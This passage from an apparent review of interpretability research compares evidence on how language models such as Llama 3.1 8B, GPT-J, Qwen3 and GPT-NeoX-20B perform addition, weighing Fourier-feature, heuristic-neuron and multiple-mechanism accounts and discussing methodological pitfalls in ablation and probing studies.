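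Researchers more often test longer numbers. Barman and colleagues used a linear probe to look for residues of the inputs and the sum. Accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits, even when residues were better represented. They conclude that training can produce orderly local geometry without producing a procedure that works beyond the training range. But as they point out, a test on longer numbers requires two abilities at once, representing the number and applying the addition procedure to it. A model could therefore fail this test and still use one algorithm for short numbers.

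### Errors after an ablation and without one

Ablation results that seem to support different accounts can come from the same neurons. If a model used ten neurons, one for each last digit of the sum, setting the neuron for 4 to zero would harm only sums that end in 4, which is the kind of selective damage that Nikankin and colleagues found. Removing the short waves from the neurons' combined output would make every last digit uncertain, as when Zhou and colleagues filtered GPT-2-XL.

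The 28 neurons in Llama are more informative because they behave differently from those ten. Each writes mainly to the circle for one period, whereas a neuron for sums ending in 4 would write to five periods at once. Even a rule for residue 4 modulo 5 would need two periods, 5 and 2½, so the neurons with period 5 are closer to samples of a wave than to residue rules. For period 2, a residue rule and a wave are the same thing, because parity alternates with period 2.

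Errors that occur without any intervention are also evidence. Wen and colleagues attribute most of Qwen3-4B's errors on long sums to noise in its estimate of the carry. At one digit position, the digit was off by one in 657 of 705 errors (93%). The noise level that best fitted the errors rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The same error curve, which peaks near the points where the carry changes, fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B with an R² of about 0.7.

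This regularity suggests that the model uses one procedure for many sums, but it does not show which procedure, because a group of range neurons could also give an imprecise estimate of how close the lower digits come to a carry. The 48 errors that were not off by one need another explanation. When Wen and colleagues separated carry errors from the rest, the rest were scattered and did not follow the same pattern.

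Wen and colleagues also found the error curve in a partly trained version of a small addition network from Quirke and colleagues. In the fully trained version, the states for different digits formed more isolated groups. A noisy estimate may therefore be a stage in learning an exact rule, so noise alone does not show that a model has no algorithm.

The digits do not form a circle in Qwen's final layer, where the states for 0 and 9 are far apart instead of adjacent. This is little evidence about how earlier layers add, because the final layer has to match the model's output tokens.

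### One algorithm, many rules or several mechanisms

The best argument for a single noisy algorithm is that neurons in toy models also look untidy when examined individually. A researcher might label each one a heuristic, although together they compute clean waves. On this reading, residue neurons apply thresholds to the circles, range neurons apply thresholds to the line and the long waves, and the patchiness is noise. Removing the neurons that promote answers ending in 4 should then mostly reduce accuracy on sums ending in 4, as it did in the ablations.

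*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* takes this view of Llama 3.1 8B. It cites Nikankin and colleagues as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles, although they argue that these models have no robust algorithm. The main difficulty for the one-algorithm reading is that the waves found so far account for only part of the models' performance. That reading also does not obviously explain why some neurons detect multiples of 13.

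The argument that models use many independent rules depends on how well those rules predict which neurons matter. When Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons chosen using only a prompt's numbers and its correct answer, accuracy fell sharply. On this view, the Fourier features need little further explanation. Number embeddings already have a period of 10 because of how numbers appear in text, and many residue and range rules together will produce short and long waves in the logits. But this does not explain why the Llama neurons fall into clusters that each write to their own circle, since independent residue rules would mix the periods.

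Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that several mechanisms may also operate at once, and that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Fu and colleagues found that even small networks trained only to add can do single-token addition in several ways. If several mechanisms do coexist, each research group could be right about the part of the model its method detects. The most direct evidence that they coexist is from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses separate routes for the size and the last digit of a sum.

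GPT-J provides further support. Kumar and colleagues found that at layer 20 it represents the sum of the two tens digits with a shape that the separate digits do not account for. Removing all the directions that encode this sum lowered accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, and removing only the directions that form the shape lowered it by 35.5. Column addition uses the sum of the tens digits, but rotating whole numbers into a + b does not require it.

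In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) raise the possibility that easy and hard sums use different mechanisms. They applied the logit lens after every attention module and MLP of GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. When all the numbers in a sum were below 100, the right answer ranked first from about layers 32 to 34. For larger sums it ranked first only in the last layer, although some intermediate predictions were already about the right size at layer 28. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same mechanism might take more layers on larger numbers.

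The several-mechanisms reading fits the most results, but it also rules out the least. Researchers can test it by removing one mechanism and measuring what the model can still do. Llama still solved 24% of plain sums without the 28 neurons, so it has another source of answers, which could be a different mechanism or a weaker copy of the same one. The evidence favours the view that Llama uses shared periodic machinery for much of the calculation and other components for the rest. In GPT-J, the helix and the heuristic neurons probably overlap heavily, but no experiment has yet shown how much.

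### How the unit of analysis affects the answer

Researchers tend to find rules when they study individual neurons and shapes when they study subspaces, partly because those are the explanations they test. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules that people can recognise. Kumar and colleagues compared lines, circles, helices and similar shapes with a smooth curve, but did not test a collection of separate rules.

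The compared shapes can also miss waves. The ten possible last digits can differ in nine independent directions, and describing them fully takes five periods, but a ribbon has only one period and at most five directions. For the main quantities in Llama's addition, removing all the relevant directions at layer 28 lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while removing only the shape's directions lowered it by 0.2 points. The chosen shapes therefore miss something, which could be more waves.

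Subspaces are also hard to assign to a single quantity. About 80% of the pairs of quantities that Kumar and colleagues examined shared directions more than chance would predict. They checked each case for four conditions: the quantity was readable, its shape was well supported, the shape was not inherited from another quantity, and the quantity affected the answer through that shape. Only 46 of 1,330 cases met all four. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often (42% of cases) as a quantity's own shapes (41%).

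Experiments on whole layers provide the least evidence about whether a model uses Fourier features or heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues found that attention in GPT-NeoX-20B carries the numbers to the last position and the MLPs combine them. When they replaced the output of attention layer 14 with one from a subtraction prompt, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. The Clock algorithm, a lookup table and a bag of heuristics would all need attention to move the numbers this way.

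Baeumel and colleagues go further and suggest that the model treats one number as the argument of a function that transforms the other. They infer this because in 64% of cases, when one number ranked first after some attention module, the other never did. But the second number could be present throughout in a form that the logit lens misses, such as waves.

### Studying only correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Kumar and colleagues all ran their patching experiments only on prompts that the model answered correctly. This reduces noise, but it makes any mechanism look more reliable than it is, because it excludes prompts that an incomplete set of rules fails to cover and prompts where noise pushes an algorithm across a threshold to a wrong answer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, this matters little for Llama, where it removes 37 of 10,000 sums, but it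 removes 2,282 for Pythia.

Wrong answers can help distinguish between the accounts. Wen and colleagues tested a probe for Qwen's column sums on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and the probe was right 89% of the time. Because half of the answers were incorrect, this result implies that the model had often added the column correctly even when it wrote the wrong digit.

Mixing right and wrong answers causes a different problem. Baeumel and colleagues average the rank of the correct answer over all of GPT-NeoX-20B's larger sums, but the model gets 21% of them wrong. The correct answer may therefore appear late partly because of sums that the model never solves. Baeumel and colleagues also tested GPT-2-XL without the fine-tuning that Zhou and colleagues gave it. It solved 8% of the smaller sums and none of the larger ones, which leaves almost no correct answers to study.
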